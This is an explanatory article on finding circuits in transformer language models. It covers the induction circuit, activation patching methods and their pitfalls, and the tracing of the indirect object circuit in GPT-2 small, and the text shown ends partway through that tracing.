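# Finding circuits in transformer language models: the method, from the indirect object circuit in GPT-2 small to automated tracing

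## What a circuit is and how activation patching works

A circuit is a small part of a neural network that produces one particular behaviour, such as repeating a phrase or choosing the right pronoun. Circuit discovery means finding that part and explaining what each piece of it does. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that explains a model's outputs by the computations inside it. Most of this research studies transformers, the type of network behind ChatGPT and Claude, and much of it uses GPT-2 small, a language model with 117 million parameters that OpenAI released in 2019. The model is small by current standards, but it writes recognisable English, and researchers can intervene on every part of it repeatedly with little compute.

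### Inside a transformer

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It then computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary (about 50,000 in GPT-2) as a candidate for what comes next. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. That sum is the same for every candidate, so the ratio of two tokens' probabilities depends only on the difference between their logits. A token whose logit is 2 higher than another's is e², or about 7.4, times as likely. Circuit researchers therefore often measure a model's preference by the logit difference, which is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a wrong one.

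At every position in the text the model keeps a running vector, the residual stream. It starts as an embedding, a list of 768 numbers in GPT-2 small that encodes the token and its place in the text. In each layer the attention heads compute vectors from the stream and add them to it, and then a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) does the same. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the stream after layer ℓ as

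$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\mathrm{Attn}_k + \mathrm{MLP}_k\right)$$

where $h_0$ is the embedding. After the last layer the model multiplies the stream by an "unembedding" matrix, and the result is the logits. Since the stream is a sum, a researcher can split any logit into one contribution from each head and each MLP. The formula leaves out layer normalisation, a rescaling step that complicates the split slightly. For any one input it comes close to a fixed linear map.

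An MLP works on one position at a time. It expands the vector into a larger set of neurons, applies a nonlinear function and projects the result back. Only attention heads move information between positions. GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 heads. Heads are usually labeled by layer and number, counting from zero, so 9.6 is head 6 in layer 9.

A head has two halves, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, pulled apart. Let $x_i$ be the residual stream at position $i$. The head computes a score for each position $j$ up to and including $i$, turns the scores into weights $A_{ij}$ with a softmax, and adds a weighted sum to the stream:

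$$s_{ij} = x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j \qquad\qquad \mathrm{output}_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, x_j$$

The QK matrix (for "query" and "key") determines which positions the head attends to. The query comes from the position that receives information, and the key comes from the position that might supply it. The OV matrix ("output" and "value") determines what the head writes once it attends there. Neither matrix affects what the other determines, so a researcher can study them separately. A head may attend to the right word and still write something useless, or the opposite of what its attention pattern suggests.

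### The model as a graph

This design makes it easy to draw the model as a graph. The nodes are the heads, the MLPs, the input embedding and the output logits. An edge joins two nodes when the later one reads the earlier one's output, and because the stream carries every output forward, each head has an edge to everything in the layers after it. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) defines a circuit as a subgraph responsible for some behaviour, and traces how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

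Identifying which components are responsible for a behaviour is hard and requires experiments. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads and 12 MLPs, which gives 2¹⁵⁶ possible sets of nodes, around 10⁴⁷, even before choosing edges.

The term "circuit" comes from work on image models. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied the image classifier InceptionV1. The nodes of their circuits were features, meaning directions in a layer's activations that correspond to something recognisable, and the edges were the weights between them. Their best example was a family of neurons that respond to curves, each at its own orientation. The weights from an early curve detector to a later one of the same orientation are positive along the shape of a curve, so the algorithm can be read from the weights. Olah and colleagues also set the weights by hand according to their explanation, and the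 resulting detectors behaved much like the originals. Few later circuit studies have attempted such a demanding test.

The same essay described the main obstacle, which is that one neuron can respond to several unrelated things. One InceptionV1 neuron responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five, the single connection between them stands for 25 connections between meanings. Elhage and colleagues had so much trouble with neurons in language models that they left out MLPs and studied "attention-only" transformers of at most two layers. They called the omission a major weakness. The nodes in their circuits were attention heads. The definition in the survey by Barez and colleagues allows nodes to be either components or features. Recent work with learned features, which are directions that a separate algorithm extracts from the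 activations, has moved back toward the 2020 version of a circuit.

Attention-only models can be explained almost completely. A transformer with no layers can only learn which token tends to follow which. One layer adds what Elhage and colleagues call skip-trigrams, in which a head attends from the current token back to an earlier one and raises the logit of some third token. For example, if "keep" appeared earlier and the current token is "in", the head raises the logit of "mind". Because the head stores these patterns in two separate tables, one for QK and one for OV, it also makes characteristic mistakes. A head that promotes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also promote "keep … in bay".

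### The induction circuit

A second layer makes composition possible, meaning that a later head can read an earlier head's output. In Q-composition, that output enters the later head's query, and in K-composition it enters the key. Both change where the later head attends. In V-composition, the output enters the value and changes what the later head moves. In the two-layer model that Elhage and colleagues analyzed, the important composition was K-composition between one head in the first layer and several in the second. It formed the induction circuit, the first named transformer circuit.

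The circuit completes the pattern A B … A with B. In the text "We met Mrs Smith. Later Mrs", A is "Mrs" and B is "Smith". At the position of "Smith", a previous-token head in the first layer attends one step back and copies information about "Mrs" into the stream, so the vector at "Smith" also records that "Mrs" came just before. At the second "Mrs", an induction head in the second layer forms its query from the current token. Its keys come from what the previous-token head wrote. The query for "Mrs" therefore matches the key at "Smith", so the induction head attends there and its OV matrix raises the logit of "Smith".

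In symbols, write $e(t_j)$ for the embedding of the token at position $j$. After the first layer the stream at $j$ includes $e(t_j) + W_{OV}^{\mathrm{prev}}\, e(t_{j-1})$, and the induction head's score for attending from $i$ to $j$ includes the term

$$e(t_i)^\top\, W_{QK}^{\mathrm{ind}}\, W_{OV}^{\mathrm{prev}}\, e(t_{j-1})$$

If the product of the two middle matrices pairs each token with itself, this term is large exactly when the current token equals the token before position $j$. A one-layer model has no such term. Its score depends only on the tokens at $i$ and $j$, and the vector at "Smith" contains no information about the token before it.

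Elhage and colleagues checked the account in two ways. They ran the model on strings of random tokens repeated three times, where ordinary knowledge of language doesn't help, and the induction heads still attended to the token that would come next. They also found that the heads' matching and copying matrices both had mostly positive eigenvalues, as expected of matrices that map tokens to themselves.

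### Induction heads and in-context learning

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, made the much broader claim that induction heads might supply most of the in-context learning in transformers of every size. In-context learning is a model's ability to use earlier text in its input to predict later text better, without any change to its weights. They measured it as the difference between the average loss on the 50th token and on the 500th. They defined induction heads only by their behaviour on repeated sequences of random tokens, where such a head attends to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence and makes the model more likely to predict that token next.

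The evidence came from 34 models followed through training. Between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, the gap rose abruptly from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4 and stayed there. A gap of 0.4 nats means that the model gives the later token about 1.5 times the probability it gives the earlier one, in the geometric mean. Induction heads appeared in the same window. One-layer models, which cannot form induction heads, showed no such rise. Olsson and colleagues then changed the architecture so that each key could mix in the key of the previous token, which meant the model no longer needed a previous-token head. With this change, one-layer models acquired in-context learning and deeper models acquired it earlier. In small attention-only models, deleting the induction heads removed almost all in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues reported no deletions for their largest models and rated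 the evidence for those models as mainly correlational.

Later work found that the claim depends on how in-context learning is measured. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads with function vector heads, whose output encodes which task the examples in a prompt demonstrate. They used 12 models of 70 million to 7 billion parameters and measured few-shot accuracy, which is accuracy on a new question after ten worked examples. Heads with high induction scores tend to have fairly high function vector scores too, so when removing induction heads, they spared the top 2% of function vector heads. In models above a billion parameters, this reduced accuracy about as much as removing random heads, while removing function vector heads and sparing the top induction heads still reduced it sharply. On the 2022 loss measure, removing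 induction heads did more damage than removing function vector heads in models above 345 million parameters. Many function vector heads had been induction heads earlier in training, but none changed in the opposite direction.

*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) compared three model designs and also found that removing function vector heads hurt few-shot learning more than removing induction heads in all three. Induction heads matter more in some other tasks. In *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026) prompted models with examples of recalling a list in order, and removing induction heads hurt performance more than removing random heads.

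Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, intervened on training instead. In Pythia models of 14 to 160 million parameters, they estimated which training texts contributed most to induction heads, then dropped or duplicated those texts, changing at most a tenth of the data. Dropping the texts delayed the formation of induction heads, duplicating them sped it up, and in-context learning changed accordingly. Random changes of the same size had no effect. The influential texts were highly repetitive, such as XML, LaTeX and strings of garbage. This weakens the evidence, because such text could also teach a small model other ways to exploit repetition. Chen and colleagues concede that hidden confounders remain possible. They also used the 2022 loss measure, so their result does not contradict Yin and Steinhardt's.

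The induction circuit can do more than strict copying. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) proves that a two-layer version can blend evidence from longer and shorter matching contexts, much as older statistical language models did. The scale of the attention weights determines the blend. The evidence still supports the mechanism and its role in predicting repeated text, but function vector heads have replaced it as the general explanation of few-shot learning in large models.

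### Activation patching

An attention head may attend to the right word and still have no effect on the answer. Activation patching is the standard way to test whether a component matters. Researchers record the component's activation on one input, insert it while the model processes another input, and measure how the output changes.

Activation patching draws on mediation analysis, a statistical method older than transformers that separates direct effects from indirect ones. For example, a drug may act on a patient directly, and also indirectly by causing headaches for which the patient takes aspirin. In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) used the method to study gender bias, treating neurons and attention heads as the intermediate step, like the aspirin. After "The nurse said that", one of their models gave "he" a probability of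 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. After "The man said that", the figures were 31.5% and 2.4%, a ratio of 13.1. (The natural logarithm of such a ratio is the logit difference, here about −2.0 and 2.6.) To measure the indirect effect of one head, they left "nurse" in the prompt and changed only that head's value to the one it has when the prompt contains "man". Most of the effect ran through a small share of the components. Researchers can run a model with and without such a change as often as they like, whereas a medical trial can't observe the same patient with and without the drug at the same time.

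*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) used the same swap, called an interchange intervention, to test a stated hypothesis about what a network computes. Suppose a network adds three numbers, and we hypothesize that a certain location holds the sum of the first two. We run the network on (1, 2, 3), but replace the activation at that location with the one from a run on (4, 5, 6). If the hypothesis is right, the output should be 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. This exact prediction lets us test what the location contains, as well as whether it matters.

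Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, credit the form now in use to Vig and colleagues and to a 2022 paper by Meng and colleagues, who studied how models recall facts. It takes three runs:

1. **Clean run.** The model processes a prompt that elicits the behaviour, and the researcher saves every activation.
2. **Corrupted run.** The model processes a matched prompt from which the relevant information is missing or in which it is different.
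3. **Patched run.** The model processes the corrupted prompt again, but one component gets its saved clean value. Everything downstream of it recomputes as normal.

Here is an invented example. The clean prompt is "We met Mrs Smith. Later Mrs" and the corrupted one is "We met Mrs Jones. Later Mrs". The score is the logit of "Smith" minus the logit of "Jones". Say it is 3 on the clean prompt, which makes "Smith" about 20 times as likely as "Jones", and −1 on the corrupted one, which makes "Jones" about 2.7 times as likely as "Smith". Now patch the output of one induction head at the last position, and suppose the score comes out at 2. The share of the gap that the patch recovers is

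$$\frac{\text{patched} - \text{corrupted}}{\text{clean} - \text{corrupted}} = \frac{2-(-1)}{3-(-1)} = \frac{3}{4}$$

or 75%. One head's output was enough to carry the answer most of the way back.

Recovery scores for different components need not add up to 100%, so a score of 75% does not mean that the head does 75% of the work. If one head passes all the relevant information to a second, which passes it on to the logits, patching either head alone recovers everything. A score can also fall below zero if the component pushes against the right answer, or rise above 100% if the patch removes something that was holding the right answer back. The researcher can also run the swap in the other direction, inserting a corrupted value into the clean run. This tests whether the model needs the component, while inserting a clean value into the corrupted run tests whether that value is enough to restore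 the answer. The two tests can disagree.

Patching can only reveal the effects of activations that differ between the two prompts. In the example, the previous-token head writes almost the same thing at "Smith" as at "Jones", because "Mrs" comes before both. Patching it would recover close to nothing, even though the induction circuit cannot work without it. Detecting this head would require a corrupted prompt that changes the first "Mrs", say to "Dr".

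## Choosing the behaviour, the prompts, the score and the intervention

In the last example, one word of the corrupted prompt determines whether the previous-token head appears. Researchers make several such choices before tracing, and each affects which components look important.

### The behaviour

Wang and colleagues chose indirect object identification (IOI) because the sentences are ordinary English and a short rule solves them: pick the name that occurs only once. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", that name is Mary, the indirect object, rather than John, the repeated subject.

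The sentences come from 15 templates, such as "While John and Mary were working at the store, John gave a drink to", with names drawn from a list of 100 English first names. Every name, place and object is a single token, so a given position has the same grammatical role in every sentence built from one template. Each template comes in two name orders, ABBA and BABA, where A is the right answer and B is the subject. "Mary and John … John" is ABBA, and "John and Mary … John" is BABA. With only ABBA sentences, a head that always attended to the first name would seem to solve the task.

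Searching for the mechanism makes sense only if the model can do the task. Across 100,000 sentences, GPT-2 small had a mean logit difference of 3.56, which makes the right name about 35 times as likely as the wrong one. It scored the right name higher in 99.3% of sentences, though the right name's mean probability was only 49%. Most of the remaining probability went to words that were neither name. A circuit found with the logit difference therefore explains how the model chooses between the two names, but not how it comes to produce a name at all.

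Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, define a behaviour as a set of input-output pairs on a stated dataset, and warn that an explanation that fits one dataset may fail on another. A dataset can also bring in mechanisms that nobody meant to study. In their example, the prompts ask which of two animals is bigger, and some components raise the logit of the more common word. If half the prompts ask for the smaller animal instead, those contributions cancel on average. But errors can cancel too, so an explanation that overshoots on some prompts and undershoots on others will look more accurate than it is.

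### The corrupted prompt

Patching traces only the difference between two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, show this with several corruptions of one IOI sentence, "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to". Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, use a pair of prompts that differ only in the order of the names. The table combines these examples. The correct answer to the clean prompt is "Mary", the second name.

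| Names in the corrupted prompt | What changes | What patching can trace |
|---|---|---|
| John and Alice … John | The right answer's identity | Where the model represents the names themselves |
| John and Mary … Mary | The right answer's identity and position | Both together |
| Mary and John … Mary | The right answer's identity | Identity, with position held fixed |
| Mary and John … John | The right answer's position | Position, with identity held fixed |
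| John and Mary … Alice | No name repeats | Whatever depends on the repetition |
| Alice and Bob … Charlie | Every name, and no name repeats | Everything that handles the names |

The choice of which names to corrupt can change which heads patching finds. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, patched one head at a time to look for the three Name Mover heads, which copy the right name to the output. They found one of the three when they corrupted the second mention of the subject and scored by logit difference, but almost every variant of the method found all three when they corrupted the first two names instead.

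For most of their work, Wang and colleagues used the last corruption in the table, which puts three unrelated random names in the same template. It removes the original names and the repetition of one of them but keeps the grammar. A component that only detects that a name should come next behaves the same on both prompts, so it stays out of the circuit. Heimersheim and Nanda make the same point with "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between these prompts finds components that distinguish the two people, but not components that detect that the answer is a country.

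More recent work often uses several corruptions. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026), a study of multiple-choice questions, swaps the letter of the correct option in one experiment and its content in another. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend small changes to the prompt while exploring, since these narrow down what each component tracks. They recommend confirming a finished circuit with prompts that vary everything it is supposed to handle.

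### The score

Zhang and Nanda compared three ways to score a patch: the probability of the right answer, the logit difference, and the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's whole output distribution $P$ has moved from the clean one:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_{\text{clean}}\,\|\,P) = \sum_{t} P_{\text{clean}}(t)\,\log\frac{P_{\text{clean}}(t)}{P(t)}$$

The sum runs over every token $t$ in the vocabulary.

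The logit difference works well for transformers because it is close to a linear function of the residual stream. A head that writes +1 toward "Mary" over "John" gets a score of 1 regardless of the other heads' outputs. The effect of a logit change on probability depends on the starting probability, so adding 2 to a token's logit can raise its probability from 0.2% to about 1.5%, or from 20% to about 65%. A head that raises the logits of all names equally also leaves the logit difference unchanged, though it would raise the probability of the correct name.

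Probability also cannot fall below zero, and this can hide components that work against the right answer. GPT-2 small has two such heads on the IOI task, 10.7 and 11.10. Zhang and Nanda counted a head as found if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the mean over all heads. In their corrupted run, the right name had a probability of only 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than that. A head working against the answer had to lower it by 0.027 to be found, and 11.10 was missed because it lowered it by only 0.022. When they used three random names as the corruption, the starting probability was 0.0005, and they found neither head using probability. Using the logit difference, they found both heads under either corruption.

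Probability can also exaggerate how concentrated a computation is. Zhang and Nanda patched the MLPs of GPT-2 XL on prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in". The effects at the subject's last token ("Tower") were 4.33 times as large as those at its middle tokens when measured by probability, but only 1.22 times as large when measured by logit difference. An influential 2022 account of how models recall facts had identified the last subject token as important, so the choice of score affects how strong the evidence for that account looks.

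The corrupted run usually gives the wrong answer a high logit, so a patch that merely damages the model will lower that logit, and the change in logit difference will look like a partial recovery. Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking the two logits separately. KL divergence doesn't require choosing a wrong answer, and it penalizes any departure from the clean output, including an improvement. But it also measures changes unrelated to the task. Accuracy, meaning how often the right answer ranks first, misses a component that contributes a lot without changing the top answer, and can attribute the whole effect to one that does change it. It is more useful for confirming a circuit than for finding one. Computing several scores takes almost no extra compute once the model has run, and when they conflict, Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most.

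### What to put in place of an activation

Ablation removes a component's information from a run, and there are four common substitutes for the original activation.

Zero ablation sets the activation to zero. Zero has no special meaning inside a trained network, and later components may depend on an activation's average value as a constant offset. Wang and colleagues got noisy results from zero ablation.

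Mean ablation replaces a component's activation with its average over a set of prompts. This removes information that varies across the set and keeps information that is constant, so the choice of set matters. If Wang and colleagues had averaged over IOI sentences, the average would have kept the information that a name repeats, because every IOI sentence repeats one. They averaged over the three-name sentences instead, separately for each template, because a given position may hold a verb in one template and a name in another.

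Resample ablation replaces an activation with its value from another prompt, which is the same operation as patching in a corrupted value. It keeps whatever the two prompts have in common.

Another way to corrupt a prompt is to add random Gaussian noise to the embeddings of the important tokens, typically with three times the standard deviation of the embeddings. This requires no second prompt, but the model has never processed such inputs, and Zhang and Nanda found signs that its ordinary mechanisms break down. On clean IOI prompts, the Name Mover heads gave the right name an average attention weight of 0.58. Under noise, they split their attention between the right name (0.26) and the wrong one (0.21). When a real name replaced another, the usual pattern survived with the two names exchanged. Restoring four earlier heads that steer the Name Movers recovered the full logit difference after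 name replacement, but only about half of it under noise. In the experiments on factual recall, noise produced a peak in the middle layers two to five times as high as replacement did. Zhang and Nanda don't conclude that the noise results are false, but they recommend replacing tokens wherever a matching prompt exists.

Replacing tokens does not remove the problem completely, because a patched run mixes activations from two prompts and may put the model in a state that never occurs in normal use. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) counts both directions of patching among the interventions that produce such states. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) cites a finding by Vaidyanathan and colleagues that patching estimates contain interaction effects, which grow with the distance between the clean and the patched activation. This is another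 reason to keep the two prompts similar.

The choice of substitute also affects which parts of the model count as the circuit. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, show this with a tiny transformer whose algorithm is known because it was compiled from a program. One edge in it carries nothing useful except each token's position. Positions are the same on every prompt, so resampling leaves that information intact and the edge looks unnecessary. Zero ablation destroys the information, so the edge looks essential. Both results are correct, because the two ablations set different tasks, one with the positions supplied and one without. In the same way, they suggest zero ablation for researchers who want the IOI circuit to include the mechanism that determines that a name should come next, and mean ablation for those who don't.

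### Which way to patch

Heimersheim and Nanda call patching clean values into a corrupted run "denoising" and patching corrupted values into a clean run "noising". The names do not refer to Gaussian noise. Denoising tests whether the patched activations are sufficient for the behaviour, and noising tests whether they are necessary.

Suppose a component C feeds the output and reads two earlier components, A and B. If C needs both of them (an AND gate), denoising A or B alone achieves nothing, because the other still has its corrupted value, so denoising one component at a time finds only C. Noising either one breaks the behaviour, so noising finds all three. If C needs only one of them (an OR gate), noising A or B alone does nothing, because the other still supplies the signal. Noising then finds only C, while denoising finds all three. Both arrangements occur in transformers. A head that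 needs an earlier head's output behaves like an AND gate, and heads that duplicate each other's work behave like an OR gate. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves that, in an idealized model, patching any single component can flip the answer even when removing any single one doesn't.

A second toy example from Heimersheim and Nanda shows why a successful denoising patch gives little information about earlier components. A model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A previous-token head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer combines the two words and raises the logit of "Prize". With random words as the corrupted prompt, denoising the neuron alone restores the answer, since its clean value already depends on the clean values of everything upstream. Denoising the head alone doesn't restore the answer, so a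 researcher who only denoised could miss the head. Noising finds the head, the neuron and both word embeddings.

The same asymmetry applies to groups of components. Denoising can restore the behaviour by patching only a cross-section of the circuit, a set of parts that all the relevant information passes through. To show that a circuit is the whole mechanism, a researcher would instead run the clean prompt, corrupt everything outside the circuit and check that the behaviour survives.

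### Nodes, edges and paths

When a researcher patches a node, the change reaches every later component. Node patching takes little compute, so it is a practical way to begin. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend starting with the whole residual stream at each layer and position, then moving to single heads and MLPs. In their 2022 work on factual recall, Meng and colleagues instead patched several neighbouring MLP layers at once. Zhang and Nanda repeated this with windows of 3, 5 and 10 layers, and the peak effect was 1.40 to 1.75 times as large as the sum of the single-layer effects. An effect measured by patching a window therefore can't be attributed to its middle layer.

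Node patching also can't distinguish between some structures. Component A might affect the output only through B, or it might affect the output directly while B reads A and amplifies the signal. Patching A and B one at a time gives similar results in both cases. To tell them apart, the researcher has to change what A sends along one route while keeping the other routes unchanged.

Path patching does this. In the version that Wang and colleagues introduced, the researcher picks a sender, which is one attention head, and one or more receivers. A receiver can be the query, key or value input of a later head, or the final state of the residual stream. The procedure takes four runs of the model:

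1. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and save all activations.
2. Run it on the clean prompt and save all activations.
3. Run it on the clean prompt again with the sender set to its corrupted output and every other head frozen at its clean output. Let the MLPs and layer normalisation recompute. Record the value that each receiver would take.
4. Run it on the clean prompt once more with no frozen heads, but set each receiver to the value recorded in step 3. Let everything after the receivers recompute, and read off the logit difference.

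The drop from the clean logit difference measures how important the route from sender to receivers is. Wang and colleagues averaged it over more than 200 pairs of prompts. Freezing the other heads in step 3 blocks any influence that passes through a third head. If the receiver is the final residual stream, the result is the sender's direct effect on the logits. The MLPs are recomputed, so the "direct" route includes any detour through an MLP. Patching a single edge in a graph with MLPs as nodes would leave those detours out. The procedure is a form of noising, so it can miss heads that have a substitute.

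Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues extended the method to any set of routes from input to output. Take a network with two layers, $f_0$ and $f_1$, each of which adds its output to the stream. Written out in full, with a separate copy of the input for each path, it computes

$$f_1\big(f_0(x_3) + x_2\big) + f_0(x_1) + x_0$$

Normally all four copies hold the same prompt. To test the claim that the second layer doesn't use the first layer's output, the researcher changes only the prompt in $x_3$. If the claim is right, the output will not change. The number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers, so covering every path is infeasible in large models.

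This version of the method can score a hypothesis. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues applied it to the induction circuit in a two-layer attention-only model with eight heads per layer. They tested the textbook account, in which the key comes through the previous-token head and the query and value come straight from the tokens. On a scale where 0% is no better than ignoring the induction heads and 100% is a perfect match to the model's loss on every example, the account scored 28.2%. Letting the other first-layer heads pass along the tokens already involved raised the score to 48.6%. The textbook mechanism was real, but the induction heads in this model also use a good deal of information that the account leaves out.

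### Patching one direction of an activation

A component's activation can carry several kinds of information, so researchers sometimes patch only a single direction in it. For a direction $v$ of length one, patching from prompt A into prompt B gives

$$h_B^{\text{patched}} = h_B + \left(v^\top h_A - v^\top h_B\right) v$$

Distributed alignment search (DAS) uses gradient descent to find such a direction, choosing the one whose patch best produces the intended change in output. Makelov and colleagues showed that patching a direction can produce the intended change even though the model doesn't use that direction.

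Their smallest example is a network with three hidden units. It takes a number $x$, sets the units to $(x, 0, x)$ and outputs $2h_2 + h_3$, which equals $x$. Only the third unit carries the input to the output, because the output ignores the first unit (it is "disconnected") and the second is always zero (it is "dormant"). Suppose we patch from an input of 5 into an input of 1, along the direction halfway between the first two units. The hidden state changes from $(1, 0, 1)$ to $(3, 2, 1)$, and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as if the patch had replaced the stored input. This happens because the patch uses the difference in the first unit between the two inputs to change the second unit, which affects the output.

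They then found the same thing in GPT-2 small. They used DAS to look for a direction that encodes which of the two names came first, once in the MLP of layer 8 and once in the residual stream after that layer. Wang and colleagues had found no significant role for that MLP. The MLP expands to 3,072 neurons and projects back to 768 dimensions, so at least three quarters of its activation space has no effect on its output. The table shows how much each patch reduced the logit difference. At 100% the model no longer favours either name on average, and above that it favours the wrong one.

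| What they patched | MLP, layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The direction DAS found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

In the residual stream, the three rows roughly agree. (No direction there is disconnected from every later component, so Makelov and colleagues removed the part that the Name Movers' queries can't read.) In the MLP, most of the effect depends on a part of the direction that cannot influence the output by itself, and patching the entire activation slightly helps the right answer. Makelov and colleagues could even find an effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones.

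Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed DAS, objected to both the label "illusion" and the evidence for it. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, they argue that activations naturally vary in directions that later layers ignore, so a good direction will often have a disconnected part. They conclude that a test that penalizes this will reject good explanations. They try the test on the third unit of the toy network, which both sides agree carries the signal. Without that unit's disconnected part, the patch gives 1.8 instead of 5.

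That calculation leaves the trimmed vector at its reduced length of about 0.45. The formula requires rescaling it to length one, which gives a result of exactly 5, so the good direction passes. The misleading direction then passes too, because the toy network's output depends on only one direction and both trimmed vectors point along it. The toy network therefore can't be used to tell whether the test works.

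Wu and colleagues also object to the experiments on real models. The MLP patch changed the predicted name in only 4.2% of cases, in a model that gets more than 90% right, and they read this as a failure to find any structure. They point out that the percentage drop in logit difference can be large when the model's behaviour has barely changed. If the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025 with one competitor, the logit difference halves. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection, and reply that single components rarely flip an answer alone, while three with an effect this size together would. In their factual recall experiment, Makelov and colleagues learned a separate direction for each pair of facts and evaluated it on that same pair. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction may only encode "return this answer", and that DAS, like any trained model, needs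 separate test data. This is a strong objection to the factual recall result, but not to the IOI result, for which Makelov and colleagues used held-out names and templates.

Wu and colleagues repeated the IOI search and also got about 4% in the MLP and 70% in the residual stream. Neither side thinks the layer 8 MLP supplies the name order. They disagree about whether a patch that works there reveals latent structure or a mistake in the method. If patching a direction works but patching the whole activation does nothing, the result is poor evidence that the model uses that component. A study that patches directions should report both controls from the table and results on unseen prompts. A more flexible search is also more likely to mislead. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* cites a proof by Sutter and colleagues that a sufficiently expressive mapping can align any network with any algorithm.

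### What a paper has to report

Miller and colleagues break an ablation down into six choices. They compared seven well-known studies and found that no two made the same six choices, and that the measured faithfulness of the IOI circuit depends on these choices. The table adds the prompts and the score to the six, and gives the choices Wang and colleagues made when testing their circuit.

| Choice | Main options | The IOI study |
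|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Any stated distribution | 15 templates, two name orders |
| Corrupted prompts | What changes and what stays | Three random names, same template |
| Score | Logit difference, probability, KL divergence, accuracy | Logit difference |
| Units | Layers, heads, MLPs, neurons, learned features | Attention heads |
| Part of the graph | Nodes, edges, paths | Nodes (paths during the search) |
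| Replacement value | Zero, mean, another prompt's value, noise | Mean over the three-name prompts |
| Token positions | All, or specific ones | Specific ones |
| Direction | Corrupt a clean run, or restore a corrupted one | Corrupt a clean run |
| What to replace | The circuit, or everything outside it | Everything outside it |

Papers often leave some of these choices out, and *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) lists the replacement value, the score and the reference distribution as still frequently unstated. Details within a row can also matter, such as the number of prompts behind a mean or the size of the noise. Some choices follow from the claim itself. Miller and colleagues argue that researchers should ablate edges if they describe a circuit as a set of edges, and ablate at particular token positions if they describe it at those positions.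 Wang and colleagues described the IOI circuit as edges but tested it by ablating nodes, which lets clean information travel between its heads along connections outside the circuit.

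## Tracing a circuit by hand: indirect object identification in GPT-2 small

Wang and colleagues traced the IOI circuit backward from the output. They looked for the attention heads that affect the logits directly, then for the earlier heads that affect those heads, and so on back to the words of the prompt. At each step they patched each candidate head's direct path to the heads they had already found, using activations from a corrupted prompt with three random names, and kept the heads that changed the logit difference most. Then they checked which words the new heads attend to, guessed what the heads do, and tested the guess with separate experiments.

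In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model has to produce "Mary" at the position of the last word, "to". Four earlier positions also matter: "Mary", the first "John", the word after it ("went") and the second "John".

### The heads that write the answer

The first round of patching tested each head's direct path to the logits at the "to" position. Only a few heads in the last layers had a large effect. Patching 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 lowered the logit difference, so these heads normally favour the right name. Patching 10.7 or 11.10 raised it, so these heads normally work against the right name.

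From "to", the three helpful heads put an average of 0.59 of their attention on "Mary". They probably copy whichever name they attend to, and two tests support this. Across 500 sentences, the more a head attended to a name, the further its output pointed in the direction of that name's logit (the correlation was above 0.81). The second test ignored the attention pattern. Wang and colleagues took the residual stream at a name's position after the first MLP and multiplied it by the head's OV matrix, as if the head attended only to that name. They then converted the result to logits and counted how often the name was in the top five. This "copy score" was above 95% for all three heads and below 20% for the average head. Wang and colleagues called the three heads "name mover heads".

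The two harmful heads attend to the same words but write the opposite. With the sign of the OV matrix reversed, their copy score was 98%, against 12% for an average head. Wang and colleagues called them negative name movers and speculated that they hedge the model's predictions, which would limit the loss when the model is wrong. (In 2023 McDougall and colleagues showed that one head in GPT-2 small suppresses whatever token the model is already predicting.)

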